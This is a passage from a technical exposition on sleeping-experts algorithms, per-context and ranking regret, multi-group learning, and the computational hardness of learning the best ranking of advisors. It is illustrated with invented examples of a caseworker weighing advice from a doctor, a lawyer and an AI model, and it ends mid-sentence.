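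Suppose the AI model puts the claim's chance of success at 0.5, the doctor at 0.3 and the lawyer at 0.8. The combined forecast is 0.53. If the claim succeeds, the SBayes update multiplies both of the doctor's awake weights by 0.57 and both of the lawyer's by 1.52. The doctor's share on the next purely medical letter is then 48%, down from 63%. A mixed letter therefore changes how much each advisor is trusted in both contexts, even if the difficulty was entirely legal.

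### From per-advisor to per-context regret

The guarantee for contexts needs no new proof. The pair of advisor $i$ and context $c$ is awake exactly when the question belongs to $c$, so the learner's regret against that pair is

$$R_{T,(i,c)}=\sum_{t\in c}\left(\hat\ell_t-\ell_{t,i}\right).$$

The per-advisor bound covers every pair at once, including the one with the best advisor for $c$. Regret against that pair is the per-context regret. With $N$ advisors and $M$ contexts there are $NM$ specialists, so Blum and Mansour's separate rates give

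$$R_{T,c}\le 2\sqrt{T_c\ln(NM)},$$

where $T_c$ is the number of questions in the context, which the learner has to know beforehand for this version.

The error counts from the first section show how much data this takes. On 300 letters, 100 from each subject, the best advisors for each subject make 20 errors between them. The bound allows about 30 more per subject, for a total of 109, so it doesn't guarantee that the caseworker does better than the AI model alone, which makes 50. If the error rates stay the same over 3,000 letters, the bound is 481 errors, while the AI model makes 500. Over 30,000 letters, the bound is about 2,900 and the AI model makes 5,000.

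The learner can meet the guarantees for two contexts with a single reply to each mixed letter, even when a different advisor is best in each context. It only has to do as well on the mixed letters as whichever of the two advisors does better there, as long as mistakes are counted in the same way in both contexts.

### A measure of error that breaks the guarantee

In *Advancing Subgroup Fairness via Sleeping Experts*, Blum and Lykouris (2020) used this construction for overlapping groups of people, such as women and Hispanic people among loan applicants. Each group can propose its own prediction rules, and another set of specialists, awake for everyone, preserves the guarantee for the whole population. They call a decision rule unfair to a group if some other available rule would do significantly better on its members. If per-context regret is small, then, no group would gain much by leaving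 to set up its own lender. Many other definitions of fairness require equal error rates across groups, which an institution could achieve by deliberately predicting worse for the group it predicts best.

However, this works only for some measures of error. Blum and Lykouris consider the unweighted average of the false-positive and false-negative rates. For loans, these are the fraction of would-be defaulters who get a loan and the fraction of would-be repayers who don't. Suppose groups A and B have 100 people each, and 20 people belong to both. The 80 people only in A would all repay, and the 80 only in B would all default. Half of the 20 people in both groups would repay, but nobody can tell which half.

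The best rule for group A approves everyone who is only in A and refuses the shared applicants. It refuses 10 of A's 90 repayers and approves none of its defaulters, so the average of A's false-negative and false-positive rates is 1/18, or 5.6%. The best rule for group B refuses everyone who is only in B and approves the shared applicants, which also gives 5.6%. No single rule gets close to 5.6% for both groups. If the lender approves a fraction $p$ of the shared applicants at random, A's false-positive rate is $p$ and B's false-negative rate is $1-p$. One of these is at least a half, so that group's average is at least 25%. More data wouldn't help, because the example already assumes that the lender knows everything there is to know.

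With plain error the conflict disappears. Whatever $p$ is, the lender makes 10 mistakes in expectation on the 20 shared applicants, which is 10% of each group, the same as under each group's favourite rule. But the averaged rates weight the same mistake differently in each group. A bad loan to a shared applicant adds 1/10 to A's false-positive rate, because A has only 10 defaulters, but 1/90 to B's, because B has 90.

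Lenders also learn less than the caseworker does, since they never find out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Blum and Lykouris deal with this by having the learner pay for the outcomes of a few randomly chosen cases. They prove three bounds, and which one is best depends on the situation. With a million cases and ten groups, the best bound for a group with 10,000 members allows a regret of 1,000, leaving out constants and logarithms, compared with 100 if the learner saw every outcome. To get this bound, the learner looks at one random case in every hundred. For a group with 100 members, all three bounds are at least 100, so they guarantee nothing.

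### Learning from a file of past cases

Often an institution has a file of old cases and wants a fixed rule for new ones. Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, showed how to get such a rule from a sleeping-experts algorithm:

1. Put the $n$ old cases in any order and run the algorithm on the pairs of advisor and context, as if the cases were arriving one at a time.
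2. Save the weights that the algorithm used for each case.
3. For a new question, pick one of the $n$ saved sets of weights at random. Keep only the pairs whose context contains the question, draw one of them in proportion to its weight, and follow its advisor.

The weights for each case depend only on earlier cases, so every case is a fair test of the weights used on it. If old and new cases are independent draws from the same source, the average result of these tests is close to the average performance of the saved weights on new questions. The quantity of interest is the excess error in a context, meaning the rule's expected loss there minus that of the best advisor for the context. Apart from a term for bad luck in the sample, it is at most the per-context regret divided by $n_c$, the number of old cases in the context. Since the regret is of order $\sqrt{n_c\ln(NM)}$, the excess error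 is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(NM)}{n_c}}.$$

This is known as the slow rate. Sun and colleagues get it without splitting the file, because their learning rates adjust automatically. They also average the saved weights instead of picking one set at random, which leaves the expected loss unchanged.

The bound that Tosh and Hsu prove has large constants. With nine pairs and 95% confidence, it doesn't fall below 1, the largest possible loss, until the context has about 42,000 cases. The formula is therefore more useful for showing how the error scales than for estimating its size.

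Tosh and Hsu also give a simpler method that produces a readable rule, such as "if the letter is legal, follow the lawyer; otherwise, if it is medical, follow the doctor; otherwise, follow the AI model." The method starts with the best overall advisor and finds the context in which switching to another advisor would reduce errors the most. It puts that instruction at the top of the list and repeats the search until no switch helps enough. Its guarantee has a slower rate, with a cube root in place of the square root, and depends on the size of the smallest context. If the smallest context holds 1% of all cases, the term for a context with 10,000 cases is 0.22, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with 0.01 at the square-root rate.

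The order of such a list matters for mixed letters, and a table of scores is not enough to determine it. Tosh and Hsu construct two situations with the same two contexts and two advisors. The size of each context and each advisor's error rate in it are the same in both situations. Yet every list fails in at least one of them, with an excess error of at least 1/8 in some context. The situations differ in how the advisors do on the overlap between the contexts, which can't be worked out from scores by context.

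### When the error shrinks faster

At the slow rate, halving the excess error takes four times as many cases. Tosh and Hsu prove a fast rate, of order $\ln(NM)/n_c$, for yes-or-no questions if every context has an advisor who is never wrong in it. For each context, the method for this case picks an advisor with no recorded errors there, then answers a new question by majority vote among the advisors picked for its contexts. In *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk*, Ardeshir, Deng and colleagues (2026) extended the fast rate to some infinite families of contexts. Their method looks for a single rule that fits all the data and agrees with some available predictor on each context, and they prove that finding one is NP-hard in general.

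Few contexts have an advisor who is never wrong. Sun and colleagues get the fast rate from a weaker condition, the one under which second-order regret practically stops growing. Let $Z$ be the learner's loss minus the loss of the context's best advisor, on a random question from the context. The condition is that for some constant $\gamma$,

$$\mathbb{E}[Z^2]\le\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[Z]$$

for every way of dividing the weight among the pairs. In other words, a learner whose losses often differ from the best advisor's must also do noticeably worse on average, so bad weights are quick to show. If the best advisor is never wrong, $Z$ lies between 0 and 1, so $Z^2\le Z$ and the condition holds with $\gamma=1$. For yes-or-no questions, it holds with $\gamma=5$ if the likelier answer to every question has a probability of at least 60% and the best advisor always gives that answer.

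The excess error is then of order $(\gamma+1)\ln(NM)/n_c$, up to a very slowly growing term. In contexts where the condition fails, the same algorithm still achieves the slow rate. The proved constants are again large. With $\gamma=5$, 95% confidence and a file of 10,000 cases all in one context, the bound is above 0.12, so the advantage over the slow rate appears only in much bigger files.

A clear favourite in each context does not guarantee the fast rate. Sun and colleagues show this with an example, adapted here to letters. A quarter of the letters are purely medical, a quarter are purely legal, and half are both. One advisor always answers "no" and the other always "yes". The right answer is always "no" for purely medical letters, always "yes" for purely legal ones, and "yes" with a probability slightly above or slightly below one half for mixed ones.

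The advisor who always answers "no" is wrong on about a third of the medical letters, and the other advisor on about two thirds. In the legal context the rates are reversed. The learner must still choose an answer for the mixed letters, and the better choice depends on whether the probability that "yes" is correct is above or below one half. Detecting a deviation of $\varepsilon$ from one half takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ letters. If the learner always makes the wrong choice, the excess error in one of the two contexts is at least $4\varepsilon/3$. So for any learner and any size of file, some version of this example gives an excess error of at least $1/(14\sqrt{n_c})$ in one of the contexts, with a probability of at least 28%. For the fast rate, an advisor's lead must hold separately on the purely medical letters and on the mixed ones, not just on average over both.

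### The price of finer contexts

In the slow rate, the number of cases in a context matters far more than the number of contexts. Without constants, the term works out as follows:

| Cases in the context | $1/\sqrt{n_c}$ | With the logarithm, 3 advisors and 3 contexts | With the logarithm, 3 advisors and 1,000 contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.028 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.148 | 0.283 |

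Raising the number of contexts from three to a thousand less than doubles the term, while cutting the number of cases from 10,000 to 100 multiplies it by ten. Suppose a charity divides its 10,000 medical letters equally among 100 specialities. The term for each speciality is then at least 0.1. A specialist who beats the general favourite by five percentage points in one speciality may well be worth following there, but 100 letters are too few to guarantee that the learner will detect the advantage.

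Contexts may overlap, so the charity can use both coarse and fine ones. If it keeps "medical" on the list and adds the 100 specialities, the guarantee for medical letters as a whole weakens only through the logarithm, and each speciality gets whatever guarantee its number of letters allows.

The logarithm is unavoidable in general. Sun and colleagues prove this with questions described by many yes-or-no features, where each value of each feature defines a context. One feature makes the right answer slightly more likely to be "yes", but the learner doesn't know which one. With more features, an irrelevant one is more likely to look predictive by chance. For any learner, some choice of the relevant feature leads, with probability at least one quarter, to an excess error of at least $\frac{1}{64}\sqrt{\ln(2M)/n_c}$ in some context.

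In some settings, having many overlapping contexts can raise the error by much more than a logarithmic factor. Bergam, Deng and Hsu (2026), in *The price of multi-group transductive learning*, study a learner that gets $n$ questions and the answers to all but one, chosen at random, and has to supply the missing answer. They make no assumption about where the questions come from. For each context, they compare the learner's error with the error achievable if only that context mattered. If the contexts don't overlap, there is no penalty. But with $k$ overlapping contexts, the error in one of them can be $(k-1)/2$ times as high, provided that $n$ is at least $k(k-1)/2$. With 21 contexts and 210 questions, that is a factor of ten. When the questions are independent draws and some available predictor is perfect on each context, the factor is at most of order $\log^2 n$, regardless of the number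 of contexts.

### Training separately on every cell

The learner makes pairs instead of running a separate algorithm for each context because contexts can intersect. With separate algorithms, a letter that is both medical and legal would get two decisions, as *Group-wise oracle-efficient algorithms for online multi-group learning* (2024) explains. The learner can avoid this by dividing the questions into cells, each containing all the questions that belong to exactly the same contexts. Purely medical letters form one cell, and those that are also legal form another. No question belongs to two cells, so the learner can run a separate algorithm for each cell.

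The trouble is the number of cells. Ten contexts can produce up to 1,024 of them, so a file of 10,000 letters could have only about ten letters per cell. Suppose a context with $T_c$ questions consists of $K$ equal cells. The regret in each cell is of order $\sqrt{(T_c/K)\ln N}$, and adding up the $K$ cells gives

$$\sqrt{K\,T_c\ln N}.$$

With pairs, the corresponding expression is $\sqrt{T_c\ln(NM)}$. The expression for cells is therefore larger by a factor of $\sqrt K$, because each cell's algorithm has to learn from its own few questions what the others are also learning.

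Sun and colleagues show with an example that this weakness is in the method, not only in the proof. The example has $M$ types of question and $M$ contexts, and each context leaves out one type, so every type is its own cell. One of the two advisors is slightly better on every type. Picking the advisor with the fewest past errors in each cell gives an excess error of order $\sqrt{M/n_c}$. With 100 contexts of 10,000 cases each, this is 0.10, ignoring constants, compared with 0.023 for pairs.

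Cells do have the advantage of a more demanding benchmark. The algorithm for each cell competes with the best advisor for that cell, who can be different for purely medical letters than for mixed ones. If there are few cells and each has plenty of cases, training on them separately is reasonable.

### When the list omits a distinction

A per-context guarantee covers only the contexts on the learner's list. An example by Blum and Lykouris shows how much this can matter. Suppose half of all letters are medical, and the list contains "all letters" and "medical" but no context for the other half. An AI model is wrong on every medical letter and right on all the others. Two steady advisors each have a loss of 0.2 on every letter they answer. One is awake for all letters, and the other only for medical ones.

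The best policy is to follow a steady advisor on medical letters and the AI model on the rest, for an average loss of 0.1. But over all letters, the AI model's average loss is 0.5 and the steady advisor's is 0.2, so the AI model loses nearly all its weight. Blum and Lykouris analyse AdaNormalHedge, a sleeping-experts algorithm by Luo and Schapire. In the long run, it gives the steady advisor at least half of the decision on non-medical letters, which raises the average loss to at least 0.15. The guarantee still holds, because the best single advisor for all letters has a loss of 0.2. Removing the steady advisor who answers everything would leave only the AI model awake on non-medical letters and lower the average loss to about 0.1, so anyone who knew this would have a reason to exclude a decent advisor.

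Adding "non-medical" to the list solves the problem. The AI model makes no errors in that context, so the per-context guarantee pushes the learner's average loss there towards zero. Running a separate algorithm for each cell also solves it, as Blum and Lykouris prove, but requires more data, as described above.

In real data, the missing distinction may be one that nobody has thought of. Tosh and Hsu cite work on medical images, where a lung cancer classifier can have high overall accuracy but make most of its errors on rare, aggressive types. If the list has a context for lung scans but none for those types, the classifier can satisfy the guarantee and still miss the patients who need treatment most urgently. Whoever writes the list therefore determines which failures the guarantee can rule out.

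One response is to include too many contexts to list, such as every group of patients that a small decision tree can describe. It is then impossible to keep a weight for each pair of context and predictor. Okoroafor (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle*, replaces the weights with repeated calls to an optimisation routine that finds the best-scoring pair. The number of cases needed grows with the richness of the families of contexts and predictors rather than with the number of pairs, and for a broad class of problems no learner can succeed with substantially fewer.

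The guarantee is weaker for small contexts, however, because it weights the excess error in each context by how common the context is. If a context contains 1% of all questions and the target for its excess error is 0.1, Okoroafor's method needs a million cases in total, whereas Tosh and Hsu's method with listed pairs needs 10,000, leaving out constants and the factors for richness. Okoroafor shows that the lower figure is attainable even for infinitely many contexts if each question belongs to at most $k$ of them and the learner can list those $k$. The number of cases needed then depends on the logarithm of $k$, not on the total number of contexts.

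## What a single ranking of advisors can and cannot achieve

Per-context guarantees require someone to write a list of contexts. A simpler arrangement, which needs no list, is for the charity to rank its advisors once and the caseworker to follow the highest-ranked one who answers the letter. If the doctor ranks first but declines tenancy letters, those letters go to the next advisor down. A single ranking can therefore send different subjects to different advisors, provided that the advisors abstain on the right subjects.

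### Ranking regret

Kleinberg, Niculescu-Mizil and Sharma (2010), in *Regret bounds for sleeping experts and bandits*, made the best fixed ranking the benchmark. Let $\sigma(E_t)$ be the advisor that ranking $\sigma$ places highest among those awake in round $t$. Ranking regret is

$$R_T^{\text{rank}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat\ell_t-\min_\sigma\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_{t,\sigma(E_t)},$$

where $\hat\ell_t$ is again the learner's loss. Every round counts in full, whereas per-advisor regret ignores the rounds in which the advisor is asleep.

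Kleinberg and colleagues justify the benchmark with a thought experiment. If each advisor had a fixed average loss and the learner knew these averages, it would rank the advisors from best to worst and follow the best one available. They add that people seem to choose this way too, for example when they buy their favourite of the beers a shop has in stock.

The thought experiment leaves out specialisation, because a specialist's average loss depends on the subject. Take 100 medical and 100 legal letters. Advisor A errs on 10 of the medical letters and 40 of the legal ones, and advisor B on 40 and 10. The total errors are:

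| Rule | Both always answer | B abstains on medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking "A, then B" | 50 | 50 |
| Ranking "B, then A" | 50 | 20 |
| Best advisor for each subject | 20 | 20 |

If both advisors answer everything, the top-ranked one decides every letter. Either ranking then produces 50 errors, as does each advisor alone, so a learner that makes 50 errors has no ranking regret and no per-advisor regret. Only the per-context benchmark is lower, at 20 errors. If B abstains on medicine, the ranking "B, then A" assigns the medical letters to A and the legal ones to B, and also makes 20 errors.

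So a ranking can express specialisation, but the information about who is good at what has to come from the abstentions. Allowing advisors to abstain changes nothing if none of them do, and abstaining on the wrong subject is worse than not abstaining. If B declined the legal letters and answered the medical ones, the ranking "B, then A" would lead to 80 errors.

Sometimes a ranking can't make use of the awake set even when it reveals the subject. Suppose A and B answer everything, while a nurse answers only the medical letters and gets half of them wrong. The caseworker could follow A whenever the nurse answers and B otherwise, for 20 errors. No ranking can do this, because a ranking always places A and B in the same order, and the best one still makes 50 errors. Kale, Lee and Pál (2015) use the term policy regret for the stronger benchmark in *Hardness of Online Sleeping Combinatorial Optimization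 Problems*, which compares the learner with the best rule that picks an advisor for each possible awake set.

### What per-advisor guarantees leave open

In the case where B abstains on medicine, a learner with small per-advisor regret need not match the 20 errors of the best ranking. Let $m$ and $l$ be the learner's errors on medical and legal letters. Leaving out the regret terms, the guarantees against B and A are

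$$l\le 10,\qquad m+l\le 50.$$

A learner with 10 legal errors and 40 medical ones satisfies both. Adding the pair (A, medicine) as a separate specialist gives the missing inequality, $m\le 10$, and lowers the total to 20.

The gap is harmless with two advisors, because only A is awake on medical letters and the learner has to follow A. It matters when there is a third advisor, C, who answers only medical letters and errs on 40 of them. A learner that follows B on law and C on medicine makes 50 errors and has zero regret against each of the three advisors, while the ranking "B, then A, then C" makes 20 errors. This example adapts a counterexample from *One Arrow, Two Kills* (Gaillard, Saha and Dan, 2022), in which the learner has no per-advisor regret but its ranking regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

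An ordinary algorithm can end up close to this. Suppose the legal letters come first, errors are evenly spread, and an advisor's weight depends on the learner's regret against it, with the learning rate tuned for 200 rounds. By the end of the legal letters, the learner has made about 27 fewer errors than A, and A's weight has collapsed. C has lost no weight because it was asleep. When the medical letters arrive, A starts with less than 1% of the weight in the decision and needs about 89 letters to overtake C, which is too late to make much difference. The learner makes about 35 medical errors, although its regret against A and C is negative and its regret against B is only about 3. Adding the pair (A, medicine) to the pool reduces the medical errors to about 13.

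The more general guarantee of Freund and colleagues, which holds against any fixed division of trust, doesn't close the gap either. A division that gives B 99% and A 1% behaves almost exactly like the ranking "B, then A". But their theorem weights each round by the combined share of the advisors who are awake, so the 100 medical letters, on which B is asleep, together count for no more than one letter. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the closer the division gets to a true ranking, the less weight the theorem gives to rounds in which the top advisor is asleep.

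Gaillard and colleagues propose a measure that catches the problem, called internal sleeping regret. For each pair of advisors, it is the amount the learner would have gained by switching to the second in the rounds where it followed the first and the second was awake. In the example, the learner would have avoided 30 errors by following A in the rounds where it followed C. Their algorithm keeps this regret small for every sequence and runs efficiently. It doesn't require a list of contexts, because the measure groups the letters by which advisor the learner followed. But the algorithm doesn't produce specialisation if the advisors don't already specialise in what they answer. For example, when A and B both answer everything, a learner that always follows A would gain nothing by switching to B throughout.

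### Neither kind of regret implies the other

Kale and colleagues describe ranking regret and per-advisor regret as "generally incomparable", though per-advisor regret is usually smaller. The example with C has low per-advisor regret and high ranking regret. In an example of the opposite case, A and B again answer everything, including 100 added consumer letters on which each errs 40 times. Advisor D answers only consumer letters and errs on 10.

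The best ranking puts D first and makes 60 errors, 10 on consumer letters and 50 on the rest. A learner that follows A on medicine, B on law and A on consumer letters also makes 60 errors, so its ranking regret is zero. Yet it makes 30 more errors than D on the letters that D answered. Ranking regret doesn't show this because the learner offsets those errors by following A on medicine and B on law, which no single ranking could do.

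This can only happen to a learner that departs from the best ranking. If a learner followed that ranking exactly and still had regret against D, moving D to the top would improve the ranking, so it could not have been the best. Gaillard and colleagues also show that low ranking regret does imply low per-advisor regret if each advisor's losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution. That assumption rules out an advisor whose error rate depends on the subject.

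### Too many rankings

Learning the best ranking looks easy at first. Kleinberg and colleagues treat each ranking as an advisor that never sleeps and run Hedge over all of them. With $n$ advisors there are $n!$ rankings, and since the number of candidates enters the regret bound only through its logarithm, the bound is of order $\sqrt{Tn\ln n}$. For 10,000 questions, the standard bound for Hedge gives:

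| Advisors | Rankings | Regret at most |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 189 |
| 10 | 3.6 million | 550 |
| 20 | 2.4 billion billion | 920 |

The charity with three advisors can do this. With 20 advisors, the amount of data would still be manageable, but no computer could store the weights.

No method can have much lower regret in the worst case, even with unlimited computation. Kleinberg and colleagues prove this with an opponent who holds a series of contests, each time waking two advisors and setting their losses by coin flips. The opponent chooses the pairs as a sorting algorithm would, so that some ranking places the winner of every contest above the loser. That ranking follows the luckier advisor in every contest, while the learner can only guess which one it will be.

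The obstacle is therefore computation. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that a learner can't be both efficient and low in regret if it draws a ranking before it looks at who is awake, unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem in NP. Their proof shows that such a learner could be used to find the ranking with the fewest upsets in a list of match results, which is an NP-hard problem. A learner that looks at the awake set first can avoid solving this problem by keeping a separate record for each pair of players, and it still predicts matches about as well as the best ranking does. It remained open whether an efficient learner that looks first exists for awake sets of any size.

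### From rankings to DNF formulas

In *Learning Hurdles for Sleeping Experts*, Kanade and Steinke (2012) proved that an efficient algorithm with low ranking regret, for arbitrary losses and awake sets, would yield an efficient way to learn DNF formulas. A DNF formula is an OR of ANDs, such as "(court date AND new sender) OR (pain AND NOT yet seen a doctor)". Learning one means receiving random examples with their correct answers and producing, with high probability, a rule that is nearly always right on further examples. Leslie Valiant posed the problem in 1984. The fastest method that Kanade and Steinke cite, by Klivans and Servedio, takes time that grows roughly like $2^{n^{1/3}}$ for $n$ features.

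The reduction goes through a simpler kind of rule, a plain OR. Suppose the caseworker has to predict which letters are urgent from three yes-or-no features: whether the letter mentions a court date, whether it mentions pain, and whether the sender has written before. The construction has three steps:

1. For each feature, create two advisors, one awake when the feature is present and one awake when it is absent. All six always answer "urgent".
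2. Add a default advisor who is always awake and always answers "not urgent".
3. Give each letter's awake set to the ranking algorithm and predict whatever the advisor it picks would answer.

Every ranking now behaves like an OR, answering "urgent" exactly when at least one advisor above the default is awake. For example, ranking "court date present" first, "has not written before" second and the default third gives the rule "court date OR new sender". If a letter about pain comes from a previous sender and mentions no court date, the top two advisors are asleep, so the default answers "not urgent".

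Conversely, any OR can be turned into a ranking by placing its conditions above the default and all other advisors below it. The ranking and the OR make the same errors on every sequence of letters. An algorithm with low ranking regret therefore predicts about as well as the best OR, even if no OR fits the data perfectly.

Kanade and Steinke rely on earlier results to get from ORs to DNF formulas. Swapping "yes" and "no" turns a method for ORs into one for ANDs. Suppose that a DNF formula with ten ANDs is true for half of all examples. None of its ANDs is true when the formula is false, and at least one covers a tenth or more of the true cases. That AND alone is wrong on at most 45% of examples, which is slightly better than guessing. A learner that competes with the best AND can find a rule nearly as good. Boosting, the other subject of Freund and Schapire's paper on Hedge, combines many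 such rules into an accurate one.

This barrier doesn't apply to efficient algorithms for per-advisor regret, because their guarantee is much weaker than matching the best OR. In the example, it only ensures that the learner does about as well as always answering "urgent" on letters with a court date, and likewise for each of the other features.

Kale and colleagues note that the problem remains hard even without a malicious opponent, when each round's awake set and losses are drawn at random from one fixed joint distribution. The difficulty comes from the link between which advisors are awake and which are right. Specialisation creates such a link, since a doctor who answers medical letters but declines tenancy ones is awake when the doctor's advice is good.

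### Cases with efficient methods

Without that link, the problem becomes much easier. If each advisor's losses come from a fixed distribution, regardless of who else is awake, the learner can follow the awake advisor with the best average record. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the expected ranking regret then stops growing. With three advisors whose error rates are 10%, 20% and 40%, it stays below 480 no matter how many questions there are.

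People read an ordinary table of accuracy scores the same way, which misleads them if advisors choose which questions to answer. Suppose A makes 1 error on 100 easy letters and 39 on 100 hard ones, an error rate of 20%. C answers only the easy letters and gets 15% of them wrong. C has the better average, but following C on the easy letters and A on the hard ones gives 54 errors, compared with 40 from following A on both.

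The problem is also tractable when losses are arbitrary but availability is random. *Sleeping Experts and Bandits with Stochastic Action Availability and Adversarial Rewards* (Kanade, McMahan and Bryan, 2009) gives an efficient algorithm for this case, with regret of order $\sqrt{T\ln n}$, the same as when every expert is always available. The model covers a doctor who is sometimes off sick, but not one who declines legal letters.

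Efficient methods also exist if only a few advisors are awake at a time. The learner can run a separate copy of Hedge for each possible awake set. With 20 advisors and at most three awake, that means 1,350 copies. Running them takes little computation, but the learner learns slowly, as it does when it trains separately on every cell. For two awake advisors, Kanade and Steinke cite a method by Hazan and colleagues that learns nearly as fast as Hedge over all rankings. They leave open whether an efficient method can do the same for three or more.

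Finally, advisors may leave for good, as AI models do when their developers withdraw them. *Dying Experts* (Shayestehmanesh, Azami and Mehta, 2019) also gives the example of models that an institution must stop using because they discriminate. If sleeping advisors never wake again, many rankings lead to the same choices. For example, if A never leaves, the order of the advisors below A makes no difference. With ten advisors, the 3.6 million possible rankings produce at most 512 different sequences of choices, and the learner can group the rankings so that it needs only about one weight per advisor. The regret is of order $\sqrt{mT\ln n}$, where $m$ is the number of occasions on which advisors leave.

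### Settling for a multiple of the best ranking's errors

If matching the best ranking is too hard, a learner can aim to make at most some multiple of its errors. Emamjomeh-Zadeh, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Online Learning with Changing Action Sets*, do this for arbitrary awake sets and losses with a very simple rule called LEVEL. Every advisor starts at level 0. The learner follows the awake advisor with the lowest level, and moves that advisor up one level if it errs. If the best ranking makes $L^*$ errors, the learner makes at most

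$$nL^*+\frac{n(n-1)}{2}.$$

The proof shows that the level of the advisor in position $r$ of any ranking never exceeds a limit of $r-1$ plus the number of errors the ranking has made so far. When the learner follows an advisor who errs, that advisor's level rises by one. If the ranking errs too, the limit also rises by one. If the ranking is right, it followed an advisor in a better position, whose level was at least as high as that of the advisor who erred. The better-placed advisor's limit is at least one lower, so the erring advisor's level was below its own limit before it rose. Since each of the learner's errors raises one level by one, adding up the limits for all $n$ advisors gives the bound.

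LEVEL needs only the result of the advice it follows, so it would suit the spam filter that gets no feedback on blocked messages. But it evens out the number of errors across advisors instead of minimizing the error rate. On the 100 legal letters of the running example, it follows B about 80 times and A about 20 times and makes 16 errors, while following B alone would give 10. The bound is also useful only if some ranking is nearly perfect. With ten advisors and 10,000 letters, it is 1,045 errors if the best ranking errs on 1% of letters, and it exceeds the number of letters if the best ranking errs on 10%.

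Emamjomeh-Zadeh and colleagues do better if exactly one awake advisor is right in each round, as when each advisor backs a different horse in a race. Their method runs a knockout tournament among the awake advisors, and a separate copy of Hedge decides each match between two of them. If the winner is wrong, the advisor who was right must have lost a match, so the copy that decided that match made an error it can learn from. A ranking that picks the right advisor gets all of that advisor's matches right. With at most $K$ advisors awake, the multiple of $L^*$ falls from $n$ to roughly a constant times $\log_2 K$. For ten advisors with at most eight awake, the bound is about $6.3L^*+49$.

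If two advisors are right in each round, a more complicated method achieves a multiple of order $K^2$. When more than two are right, Emamjomeh-Zadeh and colleagues leave open whether any efficient method achieves a multiple that depends only on a power of $K$. They also show that matching the best ranking exactly is as hard as learning DNF formulas, even if only one advisor is ever right.

### Whether DNF learning is still hard

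The case against efficient ranking algorithms rests on the problem of learning DNF formulas efficiently, which was unsolved but not proved unsolvable. The survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) still describes an efficient learner as "conceivable". The methods it covers take $n^{O(k)}$ time for a formula with $k$ ANDs, which is practical only if $k$ is small.

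*DNF Learning via Locally Mixing Random Walks* (2025) gives an algorithm that learns a broad subclass of DNF formulas in slightly more than polynomial time, provided it can choose its own examples and ask for their labels. But the learner in Kanade and Steinke's reduction gets only random examples, so the result doesn't affect their argument.

Some of the evidence that DNF learning is hard rests on a conjecture that may be false. *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning Monotone Classes* (Bshouty, 2023) describes a theorem by Koch, Strassle and Tan that rules out certain fast learners whose output is itself a DNF formula. The theorem assumes a randomised version of the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that a standard puzzle about satisfying many small constraints takes exponential time in the worst case. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that an AI system had disproved the exponential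 time hypothesis, as *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) reported. OpenAI published the proof with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. If the disproof holds, the randomised version is false too, and the theorem rules nothing out. Either way, Kanade and Steinke's reduction needs only a learner that may output any kind of rule, and the theorem never covered such learners.

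None of these results provides an efficient DNF learner or proves that there isn't one. Judgements about open problems now go out of date quickly, though, and the same month saw proofs of several conjectures that Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, had not expected to see settled. Even an efficient DNF learner would not make rankings easy to learn, because the reduction works in only one direction. A ranking algorithm would also have to match the best OR on data that no OR fits, and the fastest method that Kanade and Steinke cite for that task has a running time that grows roughly like $2^{\sqrt n}$.

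## When trust by domain spreads influence: calculations

A regret bound limits the learner's errors but doesn't determine how many advisors end up with influence. Calculations with made-up numbers can show when influence spreads.

### How a single score concentrates weight

Suppose two advisors answer every question. One is right 83% of the time and the other 81%. The learner uses the specialist aggregation rule of Devaine and colleagues, which is the same as Hedge when everyone is awake. For two advisors the standard learning rate is $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln 2/T}$. Over $T$ rounds the better advisor can expect to make $0.02\,T$ fewer errors, so the ratio of the final weights is about

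$$e^{\,0.02\,\eta T}=e^{\,0.02\sqrt{8T\ln 2}}.$$

With 1,000 rounds, the ratio is 4.4 and the better advisor ends up with 82% of the weight. With 10,000 rounds, the ratio is 111 and the better advisor's share is 99%. A one-point lead has the same effect as a two-point lead if there are four times as many rounds.

An influence share is an average over all rounds, including the early ones when the weights are nearly equal. The better advisor's share is 67% over 1,000 rounds and 85% over 10,000, so the effective number of advisors falls from 1.8 to 1.3. By the end of the longer run, the effective number for each new question is practically 1.

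The weights hardly reflect the size of the lead. An advisor who is right two more times in a hundred gets nearly all the weight, as would one who is right thirty more times. After only 1,000 rounds, the lead may also be luck. If the two advisors err independently, the worse one has about a 12% chance of having made fewer errors by then, and so of holding more weight. After 10,000 rounds the chance is about 0.01%.

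### Three contexts and three advisors

Now suppose that half of a charity's letters are medical, 30% are legal and 20% are about consumer rights. Three advisors have these invented accuracies:

| | Medical (50%) | Legal (30%) | Consumer (20%) | All letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 70% | 83.0% |
| B | 80% | 88% | 72% | 80.8% |
| C | 70% | 75% | 90% | 75.5% |

When each advisor has a single score for all letters, A leads B by 2.2 points. With the standard learning rate for three advisors, A has more than 99.8% of the weight after 10,000 letters, and the charity's accuracy is close to 83%. If the charity chooses by context instead, it uses A for medical letters, B for legal ones and C for consumer ones. Its accuracy rises to 89.4%, the advisors' shares of influence are 50%, 30% and 20%, and the effective number of advisors is $1/(0.25+0.09+0.04)$, or about 2.6.

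Suppose an update then raises A's accuracy to 90% on legal letters and 92% on consumer ones. A now leads in every context, so choosing by context sends every letter to A, with 90.4% accuracy and an effective number of 1. But A leads by only two points on both legal and consumer letters. If the charity kept sending those letters to B and C, it would make one more error per hundred letters and keep the effective number at 2.6.

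The learner gets close to this concentration fairly quickly. With separate weights for each context and 10,000 letters in total, A ends up with 96% of the weight on legal letters and 93% on consumer ones, or about 98% of the decision overall.

In general, if $v_c$ is the fraction of questions in context $c$ and the learner follows the best advisor in each context, the influence share of advisor $i$ is

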